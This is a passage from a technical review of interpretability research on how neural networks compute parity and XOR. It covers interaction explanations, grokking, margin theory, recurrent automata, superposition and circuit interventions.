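Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. A small model, DistilBERT, classified movie reviews as positive or negative. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA) and questions that require counting or arithmetic on a passage (DROP). For both sets of questions, the explanations had to account for how likely Llama was to produce its original answer. The table compares the R² of SPEX with that of the better of two additive methods, LIME and the Banzhaf value. R² is the share of the variation in the model's output across 10,000 random masks that an explanation accounts for.

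| Task | Length of input | Average number of terms found | R², SPEX | R², best additive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Reviews | 128–255 words | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
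| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

ProxySPEX improved R² by roughly 15% to 25% over the LASSO, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Some of the interactions are easy to interpret. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was between the three sentences that human annotators marked as necessary for the answer.

Lower-order interactions account for most of what SPEX explains on short inputs. On the shortest reviews, a method that includes all pairs reaches an R² of 0.96. On the shortest HotpotQA inputs, R² rises from 0.38 for additive scores to 0.63 with pairs, 0.77 with triples and 0.84 with groups of four. The terms are also very few compared with the 2ⁿ possible, although a list of 100 is still a lot to read. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder for people to interpret than separate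 scores.

The evidence is weaker for long inputs. SPEX found fewer terms in longer reviews but also explained less of the variation, so it probably missed some. On the longest DROP passages, almost half of the variation remains unexplained. SPEX's settings also assume that groups have at most about five members, so it can't rule out larger interactions.

A high R² rules out large effects from parities of many words. A parity is +1 for half of all random masks and −1 for the other half, so if the output depended heavily on one that SPEX couldn't find, R² would be low. For reviews of 32 to 63 words, R² is 0.93, which leaves at most 7% of the variation for all such terms together. Long ANDs are harder to exclude. If an effect requires ten particular words, all ten are visible in only one of 1,024 random masks. The effect adds about 0.001 to the variance, compared with 0.25 for an equally large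 effect of one word. An explanation could miss it and still have a high R², even though all ten words are visible in the original text.

Both methods also assume that a model's behaviour on masked text reveals how it handles the original. The masks replace about half the words with a placeholder token, which produces text unlike anything people write. The interactions describe which words are present, and don't necessarily show what would happen if one word were changed to another. If a model is asked for the parity of 10110, replacing a digit with a placeholder leaves a question with no correct answer, so the model's response shows how it deals with a missing digit. A researcher would have to change a 0 to a 1 to find out whether the model computes parity.

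## How do trained networks compute parity?

Shapley values, Fourier terms and interaction indices depend only on a network's outputs, so two networks that agree on every string can get the same explanation even if they compute the answer in different ways. A researcher has to look at the hidden neurons to find out how a trained network computes parity, and it helps to know beforehand what those neurons could be computing.

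### Three networks for three bits

Merrill and colleagues describe three networks, each with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, that compute the parity of three bits. The inputs are in ±1 notation, where +1 stands for 0. The output is positive when the number of 1s is even and negative when it is odd.

The largest network has eight neurons, one for each string. The neuron for 110, which becomes −1, −1, +1, can compute ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2). On 110 the weighted sum of the bits is 3, so the neuron's value is 1. Each flipped bit lowers that sum by 2, so the value is 0 on every other string. The output layer adds the neurons for strings with even parity and subtracts the rest. This network is a lookup table, and it resembles an OR of ANDs (disjunctive normal form, or DNF) because each neuron acts as an AND of all three bits.

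A six-neuron variant keeps the detectors for the four even strings, 000, 110, 101 and 011, but covers the odd strings with only two broad neurons. One is active on 100, 010 and 110, and the other on 001, 111 and 011, so each is also active on one even string (110 and 011, respectively). The output layer corrects this by giving the broad neurons a weight of −1 and the detectors a weight of +10. On 110, for example, the broad neuron contributes −3 and the detector +10, so the output is still positive.

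The smallest network has four neurons and uses only the sum of the bits, X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Its neurons are

h₁ = 1, h₂ = ReLU(X − 1), h₃ = ReLU(X + 1), h₄ = ReLU(−X − 1),

and its output is h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃ − h₄. The sum can take four values.

| Number of 1s | X | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 + 4 − 4 = +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
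| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

The eight-neuron and four-neuron networks give the same output on every string, exactly +1 or −1, but they use different algorithms. The eight-neuron network is a lookup table, in which a different neuron is active for each of 100, 010 and 001. The four-neuron network only counts the 1s, so its activations are identical on all three. Deleting a neuron from the lookup table makes the output zero on one string, while deleting h₃ from the counting network reverses the answer on 100, 010 and 001. For k bits, the lookup table needs 2^k neurons, whereas counting needs only k + 1.

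### Inside a network as it groks

Merrill and colleagues studied what structure emerges when a network learns parity by itself. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 strings of 40 bits, where the correct answer was the parity of three of the bits. They used SGD with weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. Each of the five runs used new training strings and new starting weights, but the same 100 test strings. Test accuracy stayed near chance for a long time before jumping to 100%, a pattern called grokking.

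To measure how much of the network was in use, researchers ranked the hidden neurons by the size of their incoming weights and found the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that reproduced the full network's prediction on every string in a given set. They call these neurons the active subnetwork. Its size fell by orders of magnitude just as test accuracy jumped. Researchers can calculate this size from the training strings alone, so they can use it to notice the transition without test data.

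They also tracked the neurons that would end up in the final subnetwork and compared their average norm (the length of a neuron's weight vector) with the averages for all the other neurons and for a random group of the same size. The three averages were similar until shortly before the jump. Then the norms of the subnetwork's neurons grew rapidly, while those of most other neurons shrank towards zero. At the same time, the subnetwork alone began to reproduce the full network's answers on the test strings, and the remaining neurons became worse at reproducing them.

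Merrill and colleagues interpret this as a competition between a dense subnetwork that fits the training data and a sparse one that generalizes. Weight decay has little influence while the training error is large, but dominates once the error is nearly zero. They believe the growth in norm probably causes the jump in accuracy, but they report no experiment that prevents the growth to see whether the jump still happens. The pattern was the same with a tenth of the weight decay, and with four relevant bits instead of three.

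In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) show the same transition in the weights on the inputs. They trained a network with one hidden layer on 1,200 strings of 30 digits to predict the parity of the first three digits. While memorizing, the network had large weights on all the digits. By the time it generalized, the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits had almost vanished. Most weights moved smoothly from one solution to the other, which fits the steady movement Barak and colleagues measured during the plateau. Accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the last of the weights on irrelevant digits.

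Networks can learn parity without a long delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand networks with different settings. With too little weight decay the networks kept memorizing, with more they grokked, and with more still they generalized as soon as they fitted the training data. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) reproduced the delay with ordinary SGD on parities of 2 bits among 400, 3 among 100 and 4 among 50. Modifying the gradient for the hidden layer's weights shortened the delay to a few passes through the data in typical runs.

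### Does the number of neurons reveal the algorithm?

In Merrill and colleagues' five runs, the final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Since these are the sizes of the two DNF-like constructions, they suggest that the networks may be computing parity in one of these ways, though they call this speculation. They also note that no subnetwork was as small as four neurons, so the networks don't seem to find the four-neuron solution.

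The match in size is weak evidence, because an OR of ANDs doesn't require six or eight neurons. A DNF-like network can compute the parity of three bits with five neurons, using four detectors for the even strings, each with an output weight of +2, and one constant neuron with a weight of −1.

A counting network could also end up with six or eight neurons if some were duplicates. Suppose a ReLU neuron has incoming weights w and an outgoing weight u. Two copies with weights w/√2 and u/√2 make the same total contribution to the output. The usual L2 penalty, which sums the squares of the weights, is also the same, so weight decay does not favor merging the copies. An L1 penalty, which sums absolute values, is 41% larger for the two copies than for the original.

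The experiments of Pearce and colleagues are consistent with this calculation. With an L1 penalty, they obtained the four-neuron solution that Merrill's networks seemed not to learn. They report that an L2 penalty leads to redundant neurons on the same task. The penalty may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups also used different numbers of irrelevant bits and different measures of error. Still, the experiments show that a network can learn to count the bits.

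The size of a subnetwork also depends on the training method. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) changed the training rule but not the task. In ordinary training, some neurons receive much smaller gradients than others, and weight decay then shrinks their weights until the neurons hardly affect the output. Before every update, Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradient of each neuron's incoming weights so that it had the same length for every neuron, without changing its direction.

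They measured how evenly the network used its neurons with the participation ratio,

(a₁ + … + aₙ)² / [n(a₁² + … + aₙ²)],

where aⱼ is the norm of neuron j's outgoing weights. The ratio is 1 if all n norms are equal and 1/n if only one neuron has any outgoing weight. On a parity of 3 bits among 20, with about 2,000 training strings, ordinary training gave a ratio of 0.15 and equalized gradients gave 0.96. Both kinds of network had perfect test accuracy. With about 300 training strings, the ratio rose from 0.08 to 0.89, and accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.8%. None of these networks showed a grokking delay. Parity therefore doesn't force a network to concentrate its weights in a few neurons.

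The ratio describes the weights, however, and a network may need far fewer neurons than it suggests. Sager and colleagues removed neurons from an equalized network trained on modular addition, with 2,048 neurons in its first hidden layer. The network needed 1,692 neurons to stay at 95% accuracy when they removed those with the smallest outgoing weights first, but only 171 when they chose each neuron to remove by its effect on the training error. Merrill and colleagues also pruned by the size of the weights, using incoming weights, so their subnetworks may include neurons that the computation doesn't need.

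Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, also intervened in how networks use their neurons. On sparse parity and a noisy version of XOR, regulating the neurons' activity improved generalization most consistently, followed by making the connections sparser. Improved generalization is compatible with either counting or a lookup table, so these results don't distinguish between them.

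Recording each surviving neuron's activation on all eight settings of the relevant bits, while varying the other 37, would give more direct evidence. In a lookup table, each neuron would be active on one setting. In the six-neuron variant, four neurons would each respond to one setting and two would respond to three. If the network were counting, every neuron would have the same activation on 100, 010 and 001.

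The weights would also help distinguish a lookup table from the counting network. A lookup table's neurons together need all eight combinations of signs on the three relevant bits, while each neuron in the counting network has three positive weights on those bits, three negative ones or none. A researcher could then confirm the interpretation by deleting neurons and checking that the network gets the predicted strings wrong.

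Larger parities would make even the neuron count more informative, because for four relevant bits a full lookup table takes 16 neurons and counting takes only five. Some ambiguity might remain, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) counts how many circuits and algorithms fit a single small network trained on logic gates.

### The network with the largest margin

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) start from theory instead of a trained network and prove what the best network of a certain kind must look like. For a parity of k bits, each hidden neuron computes (u·x)^k, where u·x is a weighted sum of the input bits with no constant added. The network has one output for each of the two answers and predicts the answer with the larger output.

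The margin on a string is the correct output minus the wrong one, and the network's margin is the smallest of these over all strings. Making all the weights larger can increase the margin, so Morwani and colleagues fix the total size of the weights. They measure this size by raising the length of each neuron's full weight vector to the power k + 1 and summing over the neurons. An earlier theorem shows that if training minimizes the usual classification error plus a penalty on this size, the best possible networks approach the largest margin as the penalty shrinks to zero.

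The result holds for any network with at least 2^(k−1) hidden neurons. When such a network has the largest possible margin, every active neuron has weights of equal magnitude, but possibly different signs, on the k relevant bits and zero weight on the other bits. A neuron with an even number of negative weights raises the output for parity +1 relative to the output for parity −1, and a neuron with an odd number lowers it.

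For k = 2, two neurons are enough. Because x₁² = x₂² = 1,

(x₁ + x₂)² = 2 + 2x₁x₂ and (x₁ − x₂)² = 2 − 2x₁x₂.

When the bits are equal, the first square is 4 and the second is 0; when the bits differ, the values are swapped. Subtracting the second square from the first gives 4x₁x₂, which is four times the XOR of the two bits in ±1 notation. Both neurons give the two bits weights of equal magnitude.

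For k = 3, four neurons can do the same with cubes:

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)³ − (x₁ + x₂ − x₃)³ − (x₁ − x₂ + x₃)³ − (−x₁ + x₂ + x₃)³ = 24x₁x₂x₃.

On the string 000, this is 27 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 24. The network combines four different sums of the bits, while the counting network uses one sum throughout. Both have the same number of neurons, so one can't tell the two algorithms apart by counting neurons, even exactly.

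The proof has four main steps:

1. Take the average of (u·x)^k·χ_S(x) over all strings, which is the neuron's Fourier coefficient for S. When (u·x)^k is multiplied out, everything averages to zero except the term that contains each relevant bit exactly once. What remains is k! times the product of the weights on the relevant bits.
2. A weight on an irrelevant bit adds nothing to this average but uses up some of the permitted size, so the best neurons have no such weights.
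3. For a given sum of squares, a product is largest when all its factors have the same magnitude. The best neurons therefore weight the relevant bits equally.
4. A network's smallest margin can't exceed its average margin. Neurons of this form can be combined so that the margin is the same on every string, as in the two formulas above. The smallest margin then reaches the highest possible average, and any other network that achieves this must also consist of such neurons.

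Morwani and colleagues tested the prediction by training a network with fourth-power activations to compute the parity of 4 out of 10 input bits. The neurons with the largest norms had the predicted form, and the margin approached the theoretical maximum.

The theorem explains why irrelevant bits disappear, but it makes the task easier than it was for Merrill's networks. Raising a sum to the power k directly produces the required product of k bits, which ReLU doesn't do, but the experimenter has to know k before choosing the activation function. The theorem also excludes constants, and without them a ReLU network with one hidden layer can't compute the parity of three bits. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, flipping every input changes the output by a weighted sum of the bits. For an odd number of relevant bits, that sum would have to match the sign of the parity on every string, which is impossible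 because parity isn't linearly separable.

The theorem describes the best possible solution on all strings as the penalty shrinks to zero, but gradient descent on a limited sample may reach a different solution. The theorem also doesn't predict a small subnetwork, because splitting a neuron into suitably scaled copies changes neither the output nor the measured size. Morwani and colleagues think the results may carry over to other designs. They trained a ReLU network on modular addition with ordinary L2 regularization, and its neurons closely but not exactly matched the form that a similar theorem predicts for squared activations. This is encouraging for ReLU networks in general, but it isn't evidence about parity.

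### Networks that read one bit at a time

A recurrent network reads a string one bit at a time and updates its hidden state, a vector of activations, after each bit. It could compute parity as a two-state machine does, by switching between "even" and "odd" at every 1. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) tested whether training produces such a machine by training a recurrent network with 100 ReLU units on every string of up to ten bits.

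At intervals during training, the researchers converted the network into a finite automaton, a machine with a list of states and rules for moving between them. They recorded the network's hidden activations after each string and assigned two strings to the same automaton state if their activations were the same. They then noted which state followed when the network read another 0 or 1. The automaton reveals more about the algorithm than a neuron count does, because it shows which differences between strings the network keeps.

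The automaton first grew into a tree with a separate state for every training string, so the network was memorizing. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once enough had merged to make the automaton finite, the error dropped suddenly for all lengths at once. The network then gave correct answers on strings of up to 10,000 bits, a thousand times longer than any it had trained on.

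Training doesn't directly reward correct answers on longer strings, so van Rossem and Saxe looked for another reason why states merge. The strings 0 and 11, for example, are equivalent because they have the same parity and still do when the same bits are added to both. If the network already gives the right answers after 0 but not yet after 11, moving the hidden state for 11 towards the one for 0 will improve its answers, because similar hidden states produce similar outputs. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the training error by bringing equivalent states together. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged in the experiment were equivalent.

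In their simplified model, merging requires enough training data and small enough initial weights. In the experiments, a sharp boundary separated networks that merged their states and generalized perfectly from networks that kept the tree and did no better than chance on strings of 100 bits. The model covers only two nearby states at a time and leaves out other influences on training, such as regularization and noise.

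Even the successful network had many more than two states, because some equivalent states never merged. A standard algorithm for simplifying automata reduced them to the two-state machine. Like the number of neurons, the number of states would have been a poor guide to the algorithm, but here van Rossem and Saxe could show that the extra states were redundant. The automaton does not show how the 100 units switch from one state to another.

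That switch can be very simple if the network can multiply. In the ±1 notation, a single unit can track parity by multiplying its current value by each new bit. *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (2026) trained recurrent networks to track five separate parities over sequences of 20 steps. Networks that multiplied inputs by hidden states but were otherwise linear needed as few as five units, one for each parity. Networks that applied an S-shaped activation function (tanh) at every step learned the task with fewer than 20 units. When tanh acted only between layers and not from one step to the next, networks with one or two layers failed, and those with four or eight came close to zero error only with more than 50 units.

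## Why does a single neuron not explain parity?

Describing neurons one at a time is a common way to explain a network, but it works badly for parity. A neuron that takes the bits directly as input can't compute the parity of two or more bits unless its activation function both rises and falls. Without such a function, it can still come close enough to mislead a researcher. In trained networks, one neuron also often takes part in several computations at once.

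### What one neuron can compute

Let z be the total that a neuron passes to its activation function, including the constant b. For two bits, the totals on the four strings are

z(00) = b, z(10) = w₁ + b, z(01) = w₂ + b, z(11) = w₁ + w₂ + b,

so z(00) + z(11) = z(10) + z(01), whatever the weights are.

Suppose a neuron's activation never falls as its total input z rises, and is above some cutoff on 10 and 01 but not on 00 and 11. A higher activation requires a higher z, so z(10) and z(01) must each be larger than both z(00) and z(11). Then z(10) + z(01) must be larger than z(00) + z(11), but the two sums are equal. The same contradiction arises if the activation is above the cutoff on 00 and 11 instead. No such neuron can compute XOR, whether it uses ReLU, a sigmoid or a simple threshold. It can't compute larger parities either, because fixing all but two of the relevant bits leaves XOR or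 its negation.

We can also use this argument to find the minimum number of errors on three-bit strings. When x₃ = 0, parity is the XOR of the other two bits, so a threshold unit makes at least one mistake on those four strings. When x₃ = 1, parity is the negation of XOR, so the unit makes at least one mistake there too. It can therefore agree with parity on at most 6 of the 8 strings.

The rule "at most one bit is 1" reaches this limit. A ReLU neuron can express it as ReLU(2 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃).

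| Number of 1s | Strings | Neuron's activation | Is the neuron active? | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | No | 1 |

This neuron computes the negation of majority, which matches odd parity on 75% of strings. A researcher who checks when it is active might call it a noisy detector of odd parity, but the errors aren't noise, because they always fall on 000 and 111. Its strongest activation is on 000, which has even parity. Changing a bit from 0 to 1 never raises its activation, but changes parity from even to odd half the time. The four-neuron counting network contains this neuron, scaled by two, and needs the other three to correct it. With more bits, even the best threshold on the number of 1s agrees with parity less often, on about 62% of strings for ten bits and 59% for twenty.

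An activation function that rises and falls can avoid the problem. With bits written as 0 and 1, a single neuron that squares its total can compute XOR as (x₁ − x₂)². It can't compute the parity of three bits, because a parabola turns only once, while parity changes three times as the number of 1s goes from 0 to 3. A cosine keeps turning, so one neuron can compute parity for any number of bits:

cos(π(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_k))

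is +1 when the number of 1s is even and −1 when it is odd.

Some language models, including GPT-2, use the GELU activation function, which dips slightly below zero for negative totals before it rises. If both weights are 2 and the constant is −2.75, a GELU neuron outputs about −0.01 on 00, −0.17 on 10 and 01, and 1.12 on 11. A cutoff at −0.1 separates 10 and 01 from the other two inputs, as XOR requires, although the margin is small.

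The proof also covers only neurons that read the bits directly. A neuron in a second hidden layer can equal XOR by adding the outputs of two neurons in the first. If A and B are the two neurons from the XOR network, ReLU(A + B) is such a neuron, but explaining how it computes XOR would still require explaining A and B.

### Parities that share neurons

A network that computes several parities might use a separate group of neurons for each. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested this in *On the creation of narrow AI* with a task called compositional multitask sparse parity. As in the earlier multitask version, control bits determine which task bits count. Here, though, no two subtasks share a task bit, and several control bits can be 1 at once. The answer is the parity of all the task bits in the selected subtasks.

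Suppose three subtasks use task bits 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, and the task bits are 110100111. If only the first control bit is 1, the answer is the parity of 110, which is 0. If only the second is 1, the answer is the parity of 100, which is 1. If only those two are 1, the answer is the parity of 110100, which is 1. Michaud and colleagues call an input atomic if one control bit is 1 and composite if several are.

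The first experiment tested whether a network needs the atomic subtasks to learn the composite one. It used 64 task bits and four atomic subtasks of four bits each, so the composite answer was the parity of 16 bits. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons. When trained on equal numbers of examples of the four atomic subtasks and the composite one, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite subtask within two billion samples, typically within 200 million. When trained only on composite examples, none of 40 networks learned it within two billion samples, even though they saw five times as many composite examples.

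The atomic subtasks make the search much smaller, because there are 635,376 ways to choose 4 bits from 64 but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer learns the four small parities and the second combines them, so the network never has to find a 16-bit parity directly. Depth did help. With one hidden layer of 128 neurons, 19 of 40 networks succeeded, and with a wider layer that matched the deeper network's number of weights, 16 of 40 did. Both kinds also learned more slowly than the deeper network. But many of them succeeded without a later layer to combine the parities, so atomic examples must also help in some other way. They might, for instance, help the network identify which 16 bits matter.

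Michaud and colleagues then looked for the neurons responsible for each subtask. They trained networks with two hidden layers on two families of subtasks, {0}, {1}, {2}, {0,1,2} and {3}, {4}, {5}, {3,4,5}. Each atomic subtask used three of 18 task bits, so each composite subtask was a nine-bit parity. Although the families shared no task bits, the trained network was densely connected, with no obvious structure. They removed each neuron in turn and measured how much the error on each subtask changed. Some neurons mattered for most subtasks, including subtasks from both families.

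Michaud and colleagues next tried to keep {0,1,2} and remove {3,4,5} by pruning, starting with the neurons that mattered least to {0,1,2}. Accuracy on {0,1,2} fell quickly, but 1,000 steps of further training could restore it even after heavier pruning. That is too little training to learn a nine-bit parity from composite examples alone, so part of the original mechanism must have survived. Even after pruning as far as they could while preserving {0,1,2}, they could often recover some performance on {3,4,5} too.

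The result varied greatly between networks. Michaud and colleagues tried five random seeds at each of five widths, and in some networks pruning did remove {3,4,5} permanently. The two families therefore don't have to share neurons, but ordinary training doesn't reliably separate them. Michaud and colleagues also acknowledge that a better way of choosing neurons might have improved the results.

The researchers could separate the families by changing the network. They trained it for 10,000 more steps on {0,1,2} with a group-sparsity penalty, which is the sum, over all neurons, of the length of the vector of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Like an L1 penalty, it discourages duplicate neurons and so favours using fewer. Afterwards, they could prune more neurons without losing {0,1,2}, and could not recover {3,4,5} at any level of pruning. This is useful for building a narrower network,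 but it doesn't explain the original one, because the extra training moved the computation into fewer neurons and erased the other family.

Neurons in language models may be similarly hard to separate by task. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B to specialize it in Python code. After moderate retraining, removing random components worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python. Retraining may have rebuilt some of what pruning removed, so this is weaker evidence than the parity experiment.

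### Computing many functions with overlapping neurons

A network can benefit from sharing neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study a task called universal AND, in which a network must compute the AND of every pair of its m input bits. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). If only a few inputs are 1 at a time, the network can use far fewer neurons:

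1. Each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs, with a weight of 1 on each and a constant of −1. Its activation is the number of 1s in its subset minus one, or zero if the subset contains no 1s.
2. To read off x₁ AND x₂, take the average of all the neurons whose subsets contain both inputs.
3. If both inputs are 1, each of these neurons has an activation of at least 1. Otherwise a neuron is active only if enough other inputs in its subset happen to be 1, which is rare when few inputs are 1.

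Suppose four neurons read the input subsets {1, 2, 5, 9}, {1, 2, 7, 8}, {1, 2, 3, 10} and {1, 2, 4, 6}, which all include x₁ and x₂. If only x₁ and x₂ are 1, all four activations are 1, and so is their average. If only x₁ and x₅ are 1, the first neuron's activation is 1 and the others are 0. The average is ¼, although the AND of x₁ and x₂ is 0. Averaging over more neurons makes such errors smaller.

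The first neuron detects whether at least two of inputs 1, 2, 5 and 9 are 1. This description is accurate, but the network is supposed to compute other functions, which exist only as averages over groups of neurons. Each neuron belongs to many of these groups.

The formula x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂) turns these ANDs into XORs. If the inputs are also available, as they are in a transformer's residual stream, every pairwise XOR is a weighted sum of existing values. However, the factor of 2 doubles the error in the AND. When only x₁ and x₅ are 1 in the example, the formula gives 1 + 0 − 2·¼ = ½ for x₁ XOR x₂ instead of 1.

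Errors grow rapidly for larger parities because the sum of ANDs has more terms and larger coefficients. If each AND can be wrong by ε, the total can be wrong by 10ε for three bits and by about 29,500ε for ten. A deeper network can avoid this by XORing the bits in pairs, then XORing the results, and so on. Hänni and colleagues correct errors between such steps with layers that push slightly wrong values back towards the right ones.

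The paper gives a figure of about m^(2/3) neurons, even when the inputs themselves are in superposition. That is the width needed for deep circuits with error correction. A single layer needs only a power of log m if each input has its own coordinate, and about √m if the inputs overlap. These formulas leave out logarithmic factors, which can be large. For m = 1,000, m^(2/3) is 100. But even in the simplest construction, each neuron connects to each input with probability (log m)²/√d, where d is the number of neurons. A probability can't exceed 1, so d must be at least about 2,300, which is still far below the 499,500 pairs of inputs.

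The guarantees also require sparse inputs, so they don't cover the usual parity experiments, in which about half the bits are 1. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Hänni and colleagues prove that even a layer with random weights represents all pairwise ANDs if it is wide enough, so a probe may find a function that the network never learned to use. The same concern applies to XOR directions in language models.

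In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks on universal AND with too few neurons to give each pair of inputs its own. The networks learned a different solution from the one Hänni and colleagues constructed. According to Newgas's post *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, every neuron helps to compute every output. If so, a description of one neuron would be even less informative than in the construction with random subsets.

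Good performance with few neurons doesn't prove that a network computes in superposition. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) re-examined a different toy model that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. They found that the model mixes its inputs through a noisy residual stream and concluded that it probably doesn't compute in superposition.

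A network can also compute only so many features by sharing neurons among them. Adler and Shavit prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of problems including pairwise logical operations, a network needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons to compute m′ features.

### Reading shared neurons as codes

A group of neurons might correspond to a function even if no single neuron does. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) calls such a group a code. To compute x₃ AND x₁₁, for example, the network gives both inputs positive weights on the same neurons, and each of those neurons computes an approximate AND. Different ANDs can share neurons as long as their codes don't overlap too much.

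Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons on an OR of eight ANDs, each of two inputs, with every input used once. The weights looked formless at first. They then kept only the neurons with positive output weights and placed the two inputs of each AND side by side. In every remaining neuron, the weights for the two inputs of each AND were almost identical. The code for x₃ AND x₁₁ consisted of six neurons and the code for x₅ AND x₁₂ of five, and the two codes shared three neurons. One neuron took part in four different ANDs. The network had enough neurons to give each AND its own, so a shortage of neurons can't be the only reason for sharing. Adler and colleagues suspect that gradient descent finds overlapping codes more often because there are more of them than codes that don't overlap.

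The neurons with negative output weights provide evidence against an answer of 1. Their weights on the two inputs of an AND tend to have opposite signs, so they respond when one input is 1 and the other is 0. Adler and colleagues say these neurons essentially compute an XOR. By the proof above, one neuron can't do this alone. It takes two, the second with the signs swapped, as in the two-neuron XOR network.

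Three further results support the coding view:

- **Recovering the formula.** For each input, Adler and colleagues found the other input whose weights into the hidden layer were most similar in absolute value, and guessed that the two formed a pair. This nearly always recovered the whole formula when the network had enough training data to generalize well.
- **Comparing with random weights.** In networks trained on ANDs of four inputs, neurons with four positive weights on the same AND were much more common than in random matrices with a similar balance of signs. Errors began to appear when there was room for fewer than about two such neurons per AND.
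- **Predicting from the codes.** Another network learned to detect four consecutive 1s in a string of 128 bits. Using only the codes, Adler and colleagues could tell whether the pattern was present with error rates of about 7–8%, compared with 1–2% for the network. They identified every position where it occurred in 83% of cases.

The last result also shows that the codes leave something out, since the network is more accurate than they are. The method for recovering formulas would have a further problem with parity, because it ignores the signs of the weights. In a network that computes the parity of three bits among 40, the three relevant inputs would probably have large weights on the same neurons, so the method could group them. But the AND of the same three bits could produce the same group. In a lookup table for parity, the rule depends on which combinations of signs appear and whether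 each one raises or lowers the output.

### Forcing neurons to specialize

If networks share neurons because their design allows it, a different design might make each neuron easier to describe. To study this, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small five-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations after the ReLU and sets the rest to zero.

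Korznikov and colleagues sampled 100 neurons to measure how well descriptions fit them. A language model described each neuron from the text that activated it most, then used the description to guess whether the neuron was active in each of 20 new examples, half of which activated it. Random guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model averaged 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width, so most of the improvement came from sparsity rather than width. However, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

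The circuits were also small. In 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reproduce at least 95% of the probability the model gave to its chosen next word, and the median was 12.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, often with unrelated meanings, and each sparse neuron's activity was spread over about 20 dense ones. The dense MLP closely approximated the sparse layer, but the compression made its neurons harder to describe. In this model, much of the difficulty of describing neurons therefore came from the architecture rather than the task.

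But the model learned from simple stories, and Korznikov and colleagues note that it is too small to represent abstract reasoning. A high description score also doesn't guarantee that the description gives the right rule. If a neuron is on when at most one of three random bits is 1, the label "odd number of 1s" would score 0.75, which is higher than the average for either ordinary model.

Parity also shows how a description could fit a neuron perfectly even though the neuron doesn't compute what it describes. In a sparse layer, whether a neuron stays active depends on the other neurons, so the proof about single neurons no longer applies. Suppose the layer keeps only the largest activation. Before this selection, one neuron has a constant activation of 1, and each of 2^(k−1) others has an activation of 2 on a different string with even parity and zero elsewhere. On every even string, one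 of these others exceeds the constant neuron, so the constant neuron stays active on exactly the odd strings and "odd parity" describes it perfectly. But its activation before the selection doesn't depend on the bits, and the other neurons compute parity by acting as a lookup table of the even strings.

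## Do circuit methods find one explanation of XOR?

A circuit can explain how a network computes XOR even if no single neuron computes it. Researchers test circuit explanations by changing the network's activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. If several explanations pass, researchers can't tell from the test how the network computes XOR.

### Interchange interventions on logic gates

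An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the activation of one component. They then run the network on the base, but replace that component's activation with the recorded one. If the component stands for a variable a, the output should be what it would be if a had its source value and everything else had its base value.

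Suppose two components carry the bits a and b into a logic gate. The table shows how the gate's output changes when an intervention raises a from 0 to 1. The averages give both values of b equal weight.

| Gate | Change when b = 0 | Change when b = 1 | Average change | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | +1 | ½ | ½ |
| OR | +1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| XOR | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

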